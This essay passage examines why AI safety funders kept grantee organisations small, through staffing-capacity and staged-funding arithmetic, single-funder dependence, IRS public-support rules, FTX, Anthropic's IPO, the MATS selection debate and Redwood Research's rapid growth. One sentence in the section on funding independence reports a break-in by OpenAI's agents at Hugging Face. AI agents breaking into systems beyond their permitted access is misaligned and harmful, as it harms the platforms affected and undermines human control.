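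Those are sensible requirements for someone deciding whether an experiment is worth doing. It is less clear that they are enough for judging whether an organisation can grow from twelve people to forty in two years. Someone with years of experience reading charities' budgets and staffing plans would be better at judging that, even if they needed a technical adviser to assess the research. The census therefore gives some reason to think growth requests were harder for these grantmakers to judge than they had to be.

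Its author mainly wanted funders to write down their criteria and score applicants against them. The refusals he received contained no scores or targets, and an LTFF manager told him that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria. LTFF managers did score applications from −5 to +5, but each manager decided what a point meant. Apart Research, one of the few technical groups with about forty staff, complained of something similar. It blamed a last-minute fundraising effort partly on limited engagement from Open Philanthropy, and felt that it had missed the chance to answer the foundation's doubts. An organisation will struggle to provide the evidence a funder wants if it doesn't know what that evidence is.

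Funders employ more people now, but money has grown faster. The technical team at Coefficient Giving tripled in the year to late 2025 and roughly tripled its grants, from $40 million to over $140 million, but it still had only three grant investigators, or about $47 million in grants for each. The foundation wrote in its 2025 job notice that it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. By mid-2026 Manifund estimated that the equivalent of 70 full-time staff worked on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, 13 at Longview, and 8 each at SFF and Macroscopic. Many of those people do jobs other than investigating grants. A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving that year estimated that 30 to 60 people across all funders actually investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he had little confidence in the figure because he had spent only twenty minutes on it.

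In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) was recruiting for more than ten posts across its catastrophic-risk teams and said its biggest bottleneck was people, not funding. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers fellows the chance to co-lead grant investigations as junior grantmakers. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) warns that limited capacity could delay much of the new money by years.

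### What a funder gains by waiting

An invented example shows how much money a funder can save by starting with small grants. Suppose 100 new groups want money and 20 of them would do valuable work at full size, but the funder cannot tell which. A seed grant to one group costs $1 million, and funding three years of its growth costs $30 million.

If the funder pays for all 100 to grow at once, it spends $3 billion and gets 20 good organisations, at $150 million each.

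If the funder gives all 100 groups a seed grant first and then reviews the results, 80 per cent of the 20 good groups pass the review, as do 25 per cent of the 80 poor ones. That means 16 good groups and 20 poor ones grow, at a cost of $1.08 billion. Adding the $100 million for seed grants brings the total to $1.18 billion, or about $74 million for each good organisation. This is half the earlier cost per good organisation, even though more than half of the groups the funder chose to expand are poor. The drawbacks are that the funder loses four good groups and the other 16 start growing perhaps a year later.

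That delay could matter a great deal if powerful AI is close, since each good organisation might lose some of its value while it waits. Staging still costs less per unit of value until that loss reaches 51 per cent, because $74 million is 49 per cent of $150 million. A funder with a fixed budget should therefore stage its grants unless waiting would destroy about half of what the organisations could achieve.

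Whether staging costs less than immediate growth depends on what the funder already knows. If a share *p* of the groups is good, immediate growth costs 30/*p* million dollars per good organisation, and staging costs (1 + 30 × (0.8*p* + 0.25 × (1 − *p*))) / (0.8*p*) million. The table varies only *p*.

| Share of groups that are good | Cost per good organisation, growth at once | Cost per good organisation, seed first | Loss from delay that cancels the saving |
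|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $150m | $74m | 51% |
| 50% | $60m | $42m | 30% |
| 80% | $37.5m | $34m | 10% |

A seed grant is well worth the wait when a group is unknown. If the funder already thinks a group is 80 per cent likely to be good, another trial saves little, and a delay that reduces the group's value by a tenth wipes out the saving. The case for staging is therefore a reason to wait for evidence, but not to refuse a group that has supplied it. The seed grant was worth making only because the funder meant to act on the result, so keeping the 36 successful groups at their original size wastes the information.

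The example also depends on the review being informative. If the funder learned nothing from a year of seed funding and picked 36 groups at random, only about seven would be good, and each good group would cost about $164 million, which is worse than funding everybody at once. This is a problem for a funder that says research quality is hard to observe, because the harder it is to observe, the less the funder will learn from a cautious first year. Staging works best when a grantmaker can't tell good groups from bad on paper but usually can after seeing them work.

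Cost per organisation is also the wrong measure for a funder with more money than it can find grants for. If delay destroys a quarter of the value, staging delivers the equivalent of 12 good organisations. Immediate growth delivers 20 but costs an extra $1.82 billion, or about $228 million for each of the additional eight. That is far too much for a fund the size of SFF, but a billionaire's foundation that expects transformative AI within a few years, and has no better use for the money, might reasonably pay it.

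Coefficient Giving has used both routes in recent grants. Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into AI safety, started in mid-2024 and has since raised $50 million from the foundation for two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. This is a fast version of the staged funding that Project Tailwind now offers to founders in general. The foundation funded Resolution without a trial because it had "high conviction" from the start, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

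### Hours and dollars

The example has so far ignored the limits on a grantmaker's time, but as McAleese pointed out, a shortage of time favours fewer, larger grants. Even for a small grant, somebody has to read the proposal, talk to the applicant and write a recommendation. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), the announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, describes grants of $5,000 to $50,000 as often hard for large funders to evaluate cost-effectively. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF*, most major funders have minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

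A large grant takes fewer hours to investigate per dollar than a small one, but a single mistake loses more money. The saving in hours, taken alone, would be a reason to expect a shortage of grantmakers to produce large organisations. Suppose an investigation takes 40 hours for a $1 million seed grant and 150 hours for a $30 million growth grant (these figures are invented). The growth grant needs 5 hours per million dollars instead of 40, but a mistake costs thirty times as much.

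For the 100 groups, immediate growth takes 15,000 hours of investigation, or 750 per good organisation. Staging takes 9,400 hours (4,000 for the seed grants and 5,400 for the 36 growth grants), or about 590 per good organisation. Staging uses more hours per dollar spent, but fewer per good organisation because the grantmakers save their most thorough work for groups that have passed a trial. A funder that counts dollars moved will see its small grants as a waste of staff time, but they reduce the hours needed per good organisation as long as the funder goes on to make the large grants.

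Grantmakers spend the least time per dollar on groups that have already proved themselves, because much of the investigation is done. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), by a team leader at Coefficient Giving, says that finding a founder and creating a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing funding for past grantees, including renewals that pay for the best ones to expand ambitiously. A shortage of grantmakers is therefore a reason to expand proven groups first.

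The shortage could still hold those groups back. A commenter on the post named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why they still had room for more funding if the foundation had so much money. He noted that SFF manages with temporary recommenders who investigate for a month or two. The team leader replied that SFF mostly responds to applications, which takes less time and background knowledge than creating projects. He declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might still need money. It might want other funders, or its next project might fall below the foundation's bar. It might have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, when nobody had time to investigate again, or it might be waiting for a grantmaker to have time to assess its expansion.

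A group waiting for a decision may already have supplied all the evidence a funder could want. Coefficient Giving has tried to shorten the wait. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the foundation has removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its bar. More than half of all the grants over $20 million it has made for catastrophic risks date from 2026, when it still called staff time its main constraint. Scarce grantmaker time was also a complaint in 2023, when grants were modest, so it cannot fully explain why those earlier grants weren't larger.

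## Dependence on a single funder

A grantmaker who is sure that a group does good work may still hesitate to fund forty people, because salaries have to be paid every year. When the grant runs out, most of the staff will lose their jobs unless somebody pays again. If only one funder is rich enough to do that, it has taken on an ongoing obligation that isn't in any contract.

### What a large staff costs each year

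In 2023 the founder of a new safety organisation suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a "starter package" lasting about a year and worth $100,000 to $300,000 per person, depending on experience. The money would cover pay, computing, food, an office and equipment. The hypothetical $250,000 used earlier falls within this range. The $300,000 maximum may be low for 2026, because Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to raise salaries and buy more computing.

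The table compares the yearly cost of three organisations, at $300,000 a person, with two sources of money an organisation might turn to if its main funder left. SFF gave roughly $13 million to AI safety in its first round of 2023. Lightcone Commons is a platform Oliver Habryka launched in 2026 for donors who want to coordinate their giving. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected its first round to distribute about $20 million.

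| Staff | Yearly cost | Share of SFF's AI safety money, first 2023 round | Share of Lightcone Commons' first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.5m | 12% | 8% |
| 30 | $9m | 69% | 45% |
| 100 | $30m | 231% | 150% |

A group of five could plausibly find a new backer in either round. A group of thirty would need most of one round or nearly half of the other, would be competing with every other applicant, and would have to raise the money again the following year. Neither round could have funded a hundred people, even if the donors had refused everyone else.

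Lightcone Commons borrows SFF's method. For each applicant, a funder or evaluator draws a curve showing how much they value each further dollar it receives, and the participants then take turns giving to the applicant whose next dollar they value most. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 in the year can join as a funder. The method lets several donors share the cost of one organisation, but it leaves them little time to examine a big one. In SFF's 2026 round, each recommender had a nominal 30 hours for more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has consistently worked more than the nominal hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt badly short of time.

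The founder who proposed the starter package thought the failure of a new organisation would do little harm, because its staff could probably join another one. That is plausible for an organisation of five people, but a hundred technical staff would be about a sixth of all the technical staff McAleese counted in 2025, and most other organisations were far too small to absorb them.

### Why a satisfied funder might leave

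Funders sometimes withdraw for reasons unrelated to a grantee's work. By January 2025 Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, had stopped funding several kinds of grantee, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, groups associated with the rationalist community (an online movement with long-standing ties to AI safety) and projects on whether digital minds could be sentient.

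Open Philanthropy's grantmakers recommended grants, but the donors made the final decision. In late 2024 a grantmaker on its AI governance team said the foundation had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures in the past year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. But those donors declined most of its recommendations. A critic estimated that Good Ventures still provided at least 95 per cent of the giving the foundation influenced. The grantmaker denied this, particularly for his own team, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

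Even if the critic's figure was too high, a grantmaker in that position could not promise much future funding. She might be confident that she would still admire a group in three years, but not that the donor would still want to pay for its kind of work, which is a good reason to be nervous about funding a hundred salaries.

Dependence on a single funder is a weaker reason to prefer small organisations. Suppose one funder pays for 100 people, and each grantee has a one-in-ten chance of losing its grant in any year. On average ten people a year lose their jobs, whether all 100 work in one organisation or in twenty groups of five. But if they all work in one organisation, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that everybody loses their job at once. If they work in twenty groups and the funder judges each separately, the chance that 30 or more people lose their jobs in the same year is about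 1 per cent, and anyone dismissed can apply to many similar groups.

Spreading people across many organisations therefore protects the field if a funder loses faith in one grantee. It does not help if the funder runs out of money or leaves AI safety, because all twenty groups then lose their grants together. A funder worried about its total obligation should limit how many people it supports overall, rather than how many work at each organisation.

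A funder that loses confidence in a group of a hundred may feel obliged to keep funding it because closing it would do so much damage, whereas it could drop a group of five with little disruption. A grantmaker who foresees this has a reason to refuse the larger request at the outset.

### How much of a budget one funder should supply

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a maximum share of a grantee's budget that it will cover, but it wrote in October 2025 that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. In policy work, a group's funders affect how politicians see it, so a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors and a European group from European donors. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar to encourage grantees to diversify their funding.

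These preferences can limit headcount even if nobody objects to size. Suppose an organisation can raise $3 million a year from other donors and each employee costs $300,000 a year. If it takes half its budget from its main funder, it can spend $6 million and employ 20 people, and if it takes 80 per cent, it can spend $15 million and employ 50. To employ 100 people while taking no more than half from the main funder, it would have to raise $15 million a year elsewhere, which is more than SFF gave to the whole field in its first round of 2023.

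Many organisations accepted heavy dependence on one funder, receiving roughly 80 per cent of their budgets from Good Ventures by one estimate from early 2025. If an organisation insists on a lower share and stays small as a result, that is its own choice, and its funder may be willing to pay for more staff.

Coefficient Giving wants other donors to fund AI safety, partly because it thinks that independent donors can correct its blind spots. It admits that it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety work more valuable. It also says that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures chooses not to fund some excellent ones. It did not present any of this as a reason to keep grantees small.

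### The public-support test

American tax law also discourages charities from relying on one donor. The Internal Revenue Service may classify a charity that fails to show broad support as a private foundation. Private foundations face stricter rules, including a near-ban on lobbying, which would be a serious problem for a policy group.

According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a charity that depends on donations must generally receive at least a third of its support from the public over five years. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a legal guide, explains that public support includes government grants and gifts from other publicly supported organisations. Gifts from one individual, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support.

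Suppose a charity receives $50 million over five years, $45 million from one private foundation and $5 million from small donors. Only $1 million of the foundation's money, 2 per cent of the total, counts as public support. With the small gifts, public support comes to $6 million, or 12 per cent, far below the third needed to pass. To pass with the same total, the charity would need about $15.7 million from small donors, so the foundation could supply at most about 69 per cent of the budget.

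Recruiting a few more large donors would barely help a charity pass the legal test. If ten private foundations gave $5 million each, the charity would not depend on any one of them, but it would still fail, because only $1 million from each would count as public support, or 20 per cent of the total. It would take seventeen foundations giving equal amounts to reach the required third.

The rules leave several ways out:

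- A charity with more than 10 per cent but less than a third can still qualify if it persuades the IRS that, on all the facts and circumstances, it normally receives a substantial part of its support from the public or government. The charity in the example could try this with its 12 per cent.
- New charities have public-charity status for their first five years regardless of their actual support, as the IRS confirms in its filing tips. One founded in 2026 would first face the test in 2031, although most of its early grants would then fall inside the five-year window.
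- One bad year is not fatal. Under the rules in the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), a charity that passes keeps its status for the following year too, and risks losing it only after failing two years in a row.
- A charity can leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation. The Tax Adviser, an accountancy magazine, gives the example of a $100 million bequest to an animal shelter with yearly revenue of $20 million. The gift has to be unexpected in amount, so a regular funder's third renewal would be hard to fit under this heading.

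Donor-advised funds offer another route. These are accounts that donors hold at a sponsoring charity, which legally owns the money and makes grants on their advice. Because the sponsor is usually a publicly supported charity, a recipient has generally been able to count its grants in full as public support, even when the money came from a single rich person. In 2017 the tax authorities announced that they were considering attributing such grants to the donor, so an organisation could not safely assume that this treatment would last.

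Some organisations avoid the problem. A university is a public charity whatever its mix of donors, so CSET could take about $102 million from one foundation without endangering Georgetown's status. A charity with substantial income from services related to its mission can use a different test that counts that income.

For other charities, the test limits the share of funding that can come from one donor, and the limit is the same whatever the charity's size. But a larger charity has to raise more from small donors to pass. At $300,000 a person, a charity of five needs about $2.4 million from them over five years, and a charity of a hundred needs about $47 million. AI safety has never had enough small donors to make that easy. Still, the test probably explains little of funders' caution in the years in dispute, because its exceptions are broad and Coefficient Giving did not mention it when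 explaining why grantees should diversify.

### The FTX collapse

The danger of relying on one funder became clear in November 2022, when the FTX exchange went bankrupt. The FTX Future Fund had started that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other owners of the exchange, and had promised grants to many AI safety projects. After the bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The lawyers winding up the company later tried to recover some of the money charities had already received.

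One observer recalled that the fund had perhaps doubled the money available for AI safety, and that many people had left their jobs to start organisations. The observer guessed that hundreds of people had made career changes they would not have made otherwise. Within months the money was back to its earlier level but had to support more people, so the remaining funders became much choosier. This is one person's memory, and the observer was unsure of parts of it, but it agrees with Cotra's account of the applicants the collapse had stranded.

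Anyone who made grants in 2023 had just seen what happens when promised salaries disappear, and had good reason to ask whether a group could survive losing its main funder. The lesson has lasted. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the head of a wild-animal charity said that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

But the collapse is poor evidence that organisations should stay small. The Future Fund had made many of its grants to individuals and tiny projects, which had smaller reserves than established organisations and no dedicated fundraisers. They were vulnerable because their funder's wealth came from a single company.

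### New donors from the AI industry

That weakness may return on a larger scale. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported an opening price of $111.50. By the third day the shares had fallen to $87.64, still above the offer price.

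The listing could create a great many donors. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, described three sources of money:

| Source | Size | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, owned by the company | about $74bn at $87.64 a share | no timetable for payments |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | about $76bn at $95 a share | most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
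| The seven founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their shares | $112bn at $83 a share | not legally binding; founders cannot sell most shares for up to a year |

The employees' money could do the most to reduce dependence on a single funder, because about half the staff take part and each can choose different charities. But Anthropic has described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and donor-advised funds, where some employees will put their shares, have no minimum yearly payout. Organisations would therefore be unwise to commit this money to salaries before it arrives.

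Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimated in an interview that new charitable spending would eventually reach roughly $40 billion a year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He used a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who had estimated $370 billion in new charitable assets if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion.

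The figure covers giving to all causes. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of it went to AI safety, the field would gain about $1.9 billion a year, nearly double what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Only one of the two listings has happened. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, OpenAI's chief executive said that the company had delayed its listing to address safety concerns. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, Geneva Global also expects the new donors to pay out at rates closer to the minimum than the maximum. If they paid out 5 per cent a year instead of 10, Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year.

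Having many donors protects an organisation less if they all own the same shares. Suppose an organisation has two funders, each with a 10 per cent chance of stopping their funding next year. If those chances are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. If both funders' wealth comes from the same company and they stop only when its shares crash, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with a single funder.

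By Canelakes's arithmetic, the total promised by the company and its employees fell from about $156 billion to $144 billion between Thursday and Monday, the first days of trading. The $12 billion difference is about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. Giving could also grow faster than the share price, because Anthropic has said that its board may add another 2 per cent of the company to the Public Benefit Fund for each 50 per cent rise in value. If it did so after the first such rise, the fund would hold 7 per cent of a company worth 50 per cent more, and the fund's value would roughly double.

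How much a crash would hurt safety organisations depends on its cause. If AI stopped improving and investors lost interest, the danger these organisations exist to reduce might shrink along with their budgets. If a serious accident caused the crash, the organisations would have to lay off staff just when governments most wanted their help.

The new money also raises a question of independence. Redwood Research helped analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving pays for much of Redwood's work. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A modest connection already exists, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although KSL reported that he and Tuna had moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally. Berger denies that Coefficient Giving is the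 "Anthropic Foundation", and its grantees need not soften their findings to please anyone. Still, an organisation that judges AI companies would be more credible if some of its donors had made their money elsewhere.

Concentrated funding raises a further problem in political advocacy. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that newly rich AI employees will find only a handful of established policy groups in Washington. He expects suspicion and a backlash if they pour money into those few, so he wants donors to build a wider range of organisations with different views. This is a good reason not to make one lobbying group enormous, but it applies much less to a laboratory that tests models, because other researchers can check its results.

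### More funders, longer grants and reserves

Keeping organisations small is a poor way to deal with dependence on a single funder. It doesn't protect the staff of a five-person organisation if their only funder leaves, and it gives up whatever a larger team could have achieved. An organisation of any size is better protected by having several funders, a long grant and money in the bank.

Additional funders were hard to find in the years in dispute. According to the Manifund figures given earlier, the listed funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $151 million in 2025. A hundred-person organisation seeking half of its $30 million budget from them would have needed a tenth of everything they gave. The same funders expect to give about $778 million in 2026, so the organisation would need 2 per cent. Some of this money is double-counted, and almost a third of it comes from the OpenAI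 Foundation, so the earlier concern about AI shares applies here too. Even so, raising that half from other funders is now difficult rather than nearly impossible.

Coefficient Giving has become less dependent on one couple. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna said it had directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the total from all donors at over $1 billion, so other donors provided about a fifth across all causes. Their support would help a grantee if Good Ventures lost interest in its work, but would help less if Coefficient Giving's own grantmakers lost interest, because they advise many of those donors too.

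Funders made some long grants much earlier, including five-year grants to CSET and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A long grant gives an organisation time to look for other money, though it doesn't remove the obligation. It also lets the organisation hire people with families and mortgages, who are often the experienced managers a growing group needs. A funder worried about dependence could have offered the same terms to more technical groups.

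The funder could also have promised to pay for an orderly closure. If a funder backed 100 people at $30 million a year, it could guarantee them six months' money, $15 million, should it ever decide to leave. With a one-in-ten chance of leaving each year, the guarantee would cost $1.5 million a year on average, or 5 per cent of the budget. That is a smaller sacrifice than refusing to fund most of the staff. However, a guarantee is worthless if the funder goes bankrupt, so an organisation that fears another FTX would rather have the $15 million in its own account. Funders tend to dislike paying for reserves because money held in reserve isn't spent on research. That is a fair objection from a foundation short of cash, but a weaker one from a foundation with billions in the bank, since the money would otherwise have sat in the foundation's own account.

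By 2026 Coefficient Giving was evidently prepared to live with the risk, since it became Resolution's only funder.

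## Whether quality falls as headcount grows

An organisation could have secure funding for a hundred people and still do worse work than it did with twelve. It might hire weaker people as it grows, because it has already taken the best candidates. It might add people faster than they can learn what it is trying to achieve. Staff might also spend more of their time keeping one another informed.

Weak recruits and untrained newcomers can dilute the whole field as well as a single organisation. Suppose safety organisations hire 100 people this year. Their average talent is the same whether they join one large group or ten small ones, so a funder worried about weak recruits should limit the total number of new posts across the field. How quickly the newcomers learn depends on their colleagues. Ten established groups could probably teach ten people each better than a group of twelve could teach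 all 100, but ten brand-new groups might have nobody to do the teaching. Coordination is the only one of these three problems that gets worse simply because one organisation is large.

Fast growth fills an organisation with new people. If nobody leaves, a group that grows by 25 per cent in a year ends it with one newcomer among every five staff. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd gave 25 per cent as the yearly growth in deployed research talent. If a group doubles in a year, half its staff are new by the end, and if it doubles every six months, it has three newcomers for every person who was there at the start of the year. At least 14 of the 20 people at BlueDot in October 2026 had worked there for about six months or less. Not all newcomers need teaching, because some already know the field from earlier jobs, but departures raise the share of staff who are new.

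### The memo against mass recruitment

The 2022 memo that Kidd blamed for the general fear of growth warned that building a mass movement would lower standards across AI safety. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) set out critics' objections to recruitment and training programmes: they produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or training places, some recruits would end up making AI more capable, and too many arrived with naive opinions or simply deferred to other people's.

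At the time Kidd called these concerns "real and important". By November 2025 he confessed that he didn't really understand the worry about dilution.

The memo's argument is about how many people enter the field, so it supports keeping organisations small only indirectly. A research group can hire a twentieth engineer without creating a mass movement. A grantmaker who accepted the argument could have cut funding for training programmes, including Kidd's own, and paid established groups to expand, which would have eased the job shortage that critics complained about. Kidd suggests that grantmakers instead became suspicious of every kind of growth. If so, they applied the argument to much more than entry into the field.

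### Kidd and Habryka

Kidd thought selection could protect standards, since grantmakers and advanced training programmes can turn weak applicants away and online forums can moderate weak posts. He also doubted that growth would lower average quality, because most clever people don't yet work on AI safety. Even if the average did fall, he expected a larger field to do more good in total.

Average output per researcher can fall while total output rises. Suppose ten researchers each produce 10 units of useful work a year, and their organisation adds 20 people who produce 4 units each. The average falls from 10 to 6, but the total rises from 100 to 180. The total would fall below 100 only if the newcomers reduced the original ten's output by more than 80 units, or four fifths. A funder should still compare other uses of the money. If each newcomer costs $250,000 a year, the expansion costs $5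 million a year, and if another group could produce 120 units for that sum, the funder should back that group instead.

Habryka replied that selection gets worse as more people want to enter. Rejected applicants may feel the field has denied them resources they deserve, which gives them a reason to mislead the people judging them. Every signal a grantmaker relies on becomes noisier. In the worst case, energetic groups of outsiders try to lower the field's standards so they can get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades, which he thought came from people who would not have been in the university system in earlier decades.

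He also disputed Kidd's comparison with the leading AI companies, because he considered their rapid growth bad for the world. He pointed out that safety organisations lack the market forces that correct a company, and concluded that they need leaders with their own understanding of the field's central problems. A start-up that hires badly usually loses customers, but a charity that does so can keep its grant until the funder notices. The invented example above also no longer holds if some of the added work does harm, because part of the expansion then has a negative value. Habryka feared this outcome, expecting many inexperienced founders to end up selling training material to the big AI companies.

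Kidd admitted that he might be naive about how easily a programme can adjust its standards. But he said that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years, and that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. Habryka was astonished. He thought the typical participant had obviously become weaker over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half the participants finished the programme unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence.

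### What the MATS figures show

Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. It had accepted all would-be mentors in summer 2022 but 27 per cent for the winter 2026 programme. He said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a standard coding test had risen consistently, though he had no charts ready to show.

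Kidd rejected the claim about half the participants, but agreed that MATS had changed. A smaller share of each cohort now had the broad, theoretical outlook that Habryka valued, although Kidd thought the number of such participants had generally grown with the programme. The average participant spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, which he considered an improvement. MATS had tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but few people engaged with them.

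Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had slipped slightly. The fourth had a few more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. Some participants in the eighth had apparently never thought much about the danger of human extinction, but most were very concerned about it. This is closer to Kidd's account than to Habryka's, though it is one person's impression of two cohorts.

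The falling acceptance rate is weak evidence for either side, because it depends on the number of applicants as well as their quality. In the invented examples below, a test passes 80 per cent of suitable applicants and some unsuitable ones, and the programme then fills its places at random from those who passed.

| Applicants | Places | Suitable applicants | Unsuitable applicants who pass | Acceptance rate | Share of those admitted who are suitable |
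|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 40 | 10% | 33% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 86 | 800 | 10% | 4.3% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 86 | 100 | 10% | 4.3% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 86 | 800 | 40% | 4.3% | 57% |

In the second row the programme has become twenty times more popular with the same mix of people, and quality has not changed. In the third row most of the new applicants are unsuitable, and the share of good people falls to 30 per cent even though nobody is gaming the test. In the last row unsuitable applicants learn to pass the test, which is what Habryka fears. All three rows have the acceptance rate that Kidd reported. Habryka added that his theory predicts a falling rate, since more competition gives applicants more reason to tailor themselves to the test.

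Kidd's confidence in selection looks reasonable if a programme can add a second test that measures something new. In the third row, 270 people pass the first test. A second, independent test of equal accuracy would leave 83, of whom 77 per cent would be suitable. But if each test lets through 40 per cent of unsuitable applicants, only 17 per cent of those who pass both would be suitable. The dispute therefore depends largely on how easily applicants can fake what the selectors look for. Habryka argued from analogies and Kidd from experience at one programme, and neither offered a measurement.

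The technical scores are more informative, but they measure only part of what the two men disagreed about. Habryka suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted little besides machine-learning skill. He wanted to see individual mentors' ratings over time. If the same mentor had rated participants higher in 2025 than in 2022, a change in the mix of mentors could not explain the increase. Even then, a rating for technical work would be weak evidence of whether somebody understood why the work mattered.

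A commenter suggested a gentler explanation for any loss of strategic understanding. The earliest programmes drew on people who had followed AI safety for years. Once those people had taken part and the cohorts had grown, the average newcomer had inevitably spent less time on the subject. Another commenter said that a community that grows slowly enough can pass on its knowledge before the next newcomers arrive. This supports limiting how fast an organisation grows, but it does not set a maximum size.

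How much strategic understanding an employee needs also depends on the job. An organisation that tests AI models can employ an excellent engineer who has read little about extinction risk, provided somebody else chooses sensible tests. The arrangement fails if such engineers later choose the organisation's research or hire its next staff, because they may steer it towards problems that are easy to measure.

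### Redwood's expansion and contraction

Redwood Research tried to grow very quickly, and several people have since explained what went wrong. Two safety researchers and others in the field published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* anonymously in March 2023. They said that signing their names would have been professionally unwise and that readers should not assume they were unbiased. Redwood's leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, gave their version long afterwards in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recalling events up to about August 2025.

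Redwood had six or seven staff in mid-2021 and planned to double its technical staff every six months. Shlegeris explained that funding seemed plentiful, talented people were arriving, and FTX was near the height of its success. He said Redwood's leaders also believed they would quickly beat others at finding productive ways to manage large amounts of safety research. In an online question-and-answer session in October 2021, the leaders said they aimed to grow into a much more productive lab.

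| Date | Headcount |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 staff |
| October 2021 | 10 staff |
| January 2022 | about 12, after the first doubling |
| Mid-2022 | about 20, including many interns |
| March 2023 | 10 researchers, including people on trial |
| Late 2023 | 4 full-time staff |
| Later | 2, Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
| About August 2025 | 12 full-time staff |

Headcount rose, fell for a long time and then partly recovered, although the counts in the table don't all cover the same kinds of staff. The plan, which Shlegeris now calls "ambitious and foolish", lasted for barely two doublings, and the second depended on people who were there only temporarily.

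The critics blamed a lack of experienced people. They noted that Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, roughly the experience of a new doctoral graduate. Redwood temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people for one programme, and the critics believed many of their projects failed for lack of guidance. They counted about ten departures and several rounds of substantial layoffs. They also described a high rate of burnout, dismissals with little warning, and job trials lasting up to four months. Redwood denied that its leaders treated the working culture as a low priority.

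Redwood's chief executive at the time, Nate Thomas, replied that he shared many of the concerns. He thought Redwood's most important mistake was trying to grow too quickly, which strained its inexperienced managers and gave some staff an unexpectedly bad time. He believed Redwood had rushed partly because it didn't have a clear enough idea of the research it was meant to produce.

Thomas also recalled that Karnofsky, who sat on Redwood's board, and Cotra had each raised concerns about the speed of growth. This is a named case of people at the largest funder urging a grantee to grow more slowly; Kidd gave no such example in his complaint. Thomas had worried that waiting for complete clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute, and he went ahead, but he later decided that he had been wrong.

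The warnings did not stop Redwood from growing, and Open Philanthropy paid for most of the expansion. Thomas didn't date the warnings, so they may have come before or after the foundation's second large grant. But a grantmaker who had watched this would have had good reason in 2023 to trim the next ambitious hiring plan from inexperienced founders, which would count as reluctance in the sense used here.

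Redwood shrank for several reasons besides its size. Its leaders lost faith in one line of research, and some of the people who had joined to work on it left. Another project went badly, and its staff left too. By late 2023 Shlegeris and Greenblatt were planning to close Redwood and join AI companies, so employees who asked about job security were told they had none. The two men later changed their minds about closing Redwood.

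Shlegeris finds it hard to draw general lessons from this history, but he thinks an organisation should work out what it wants to do before it hires a lot of people. He also regrets that competing with Anthropic for recruits lowered Redwood's standards. He felt pressure to make Redwood look strong, and in that period it presented the results of an early project too favourably, for which it later apologised. Fast hiring can therefore make an organisation describe its work less accurately, even if every recruit is excellent.

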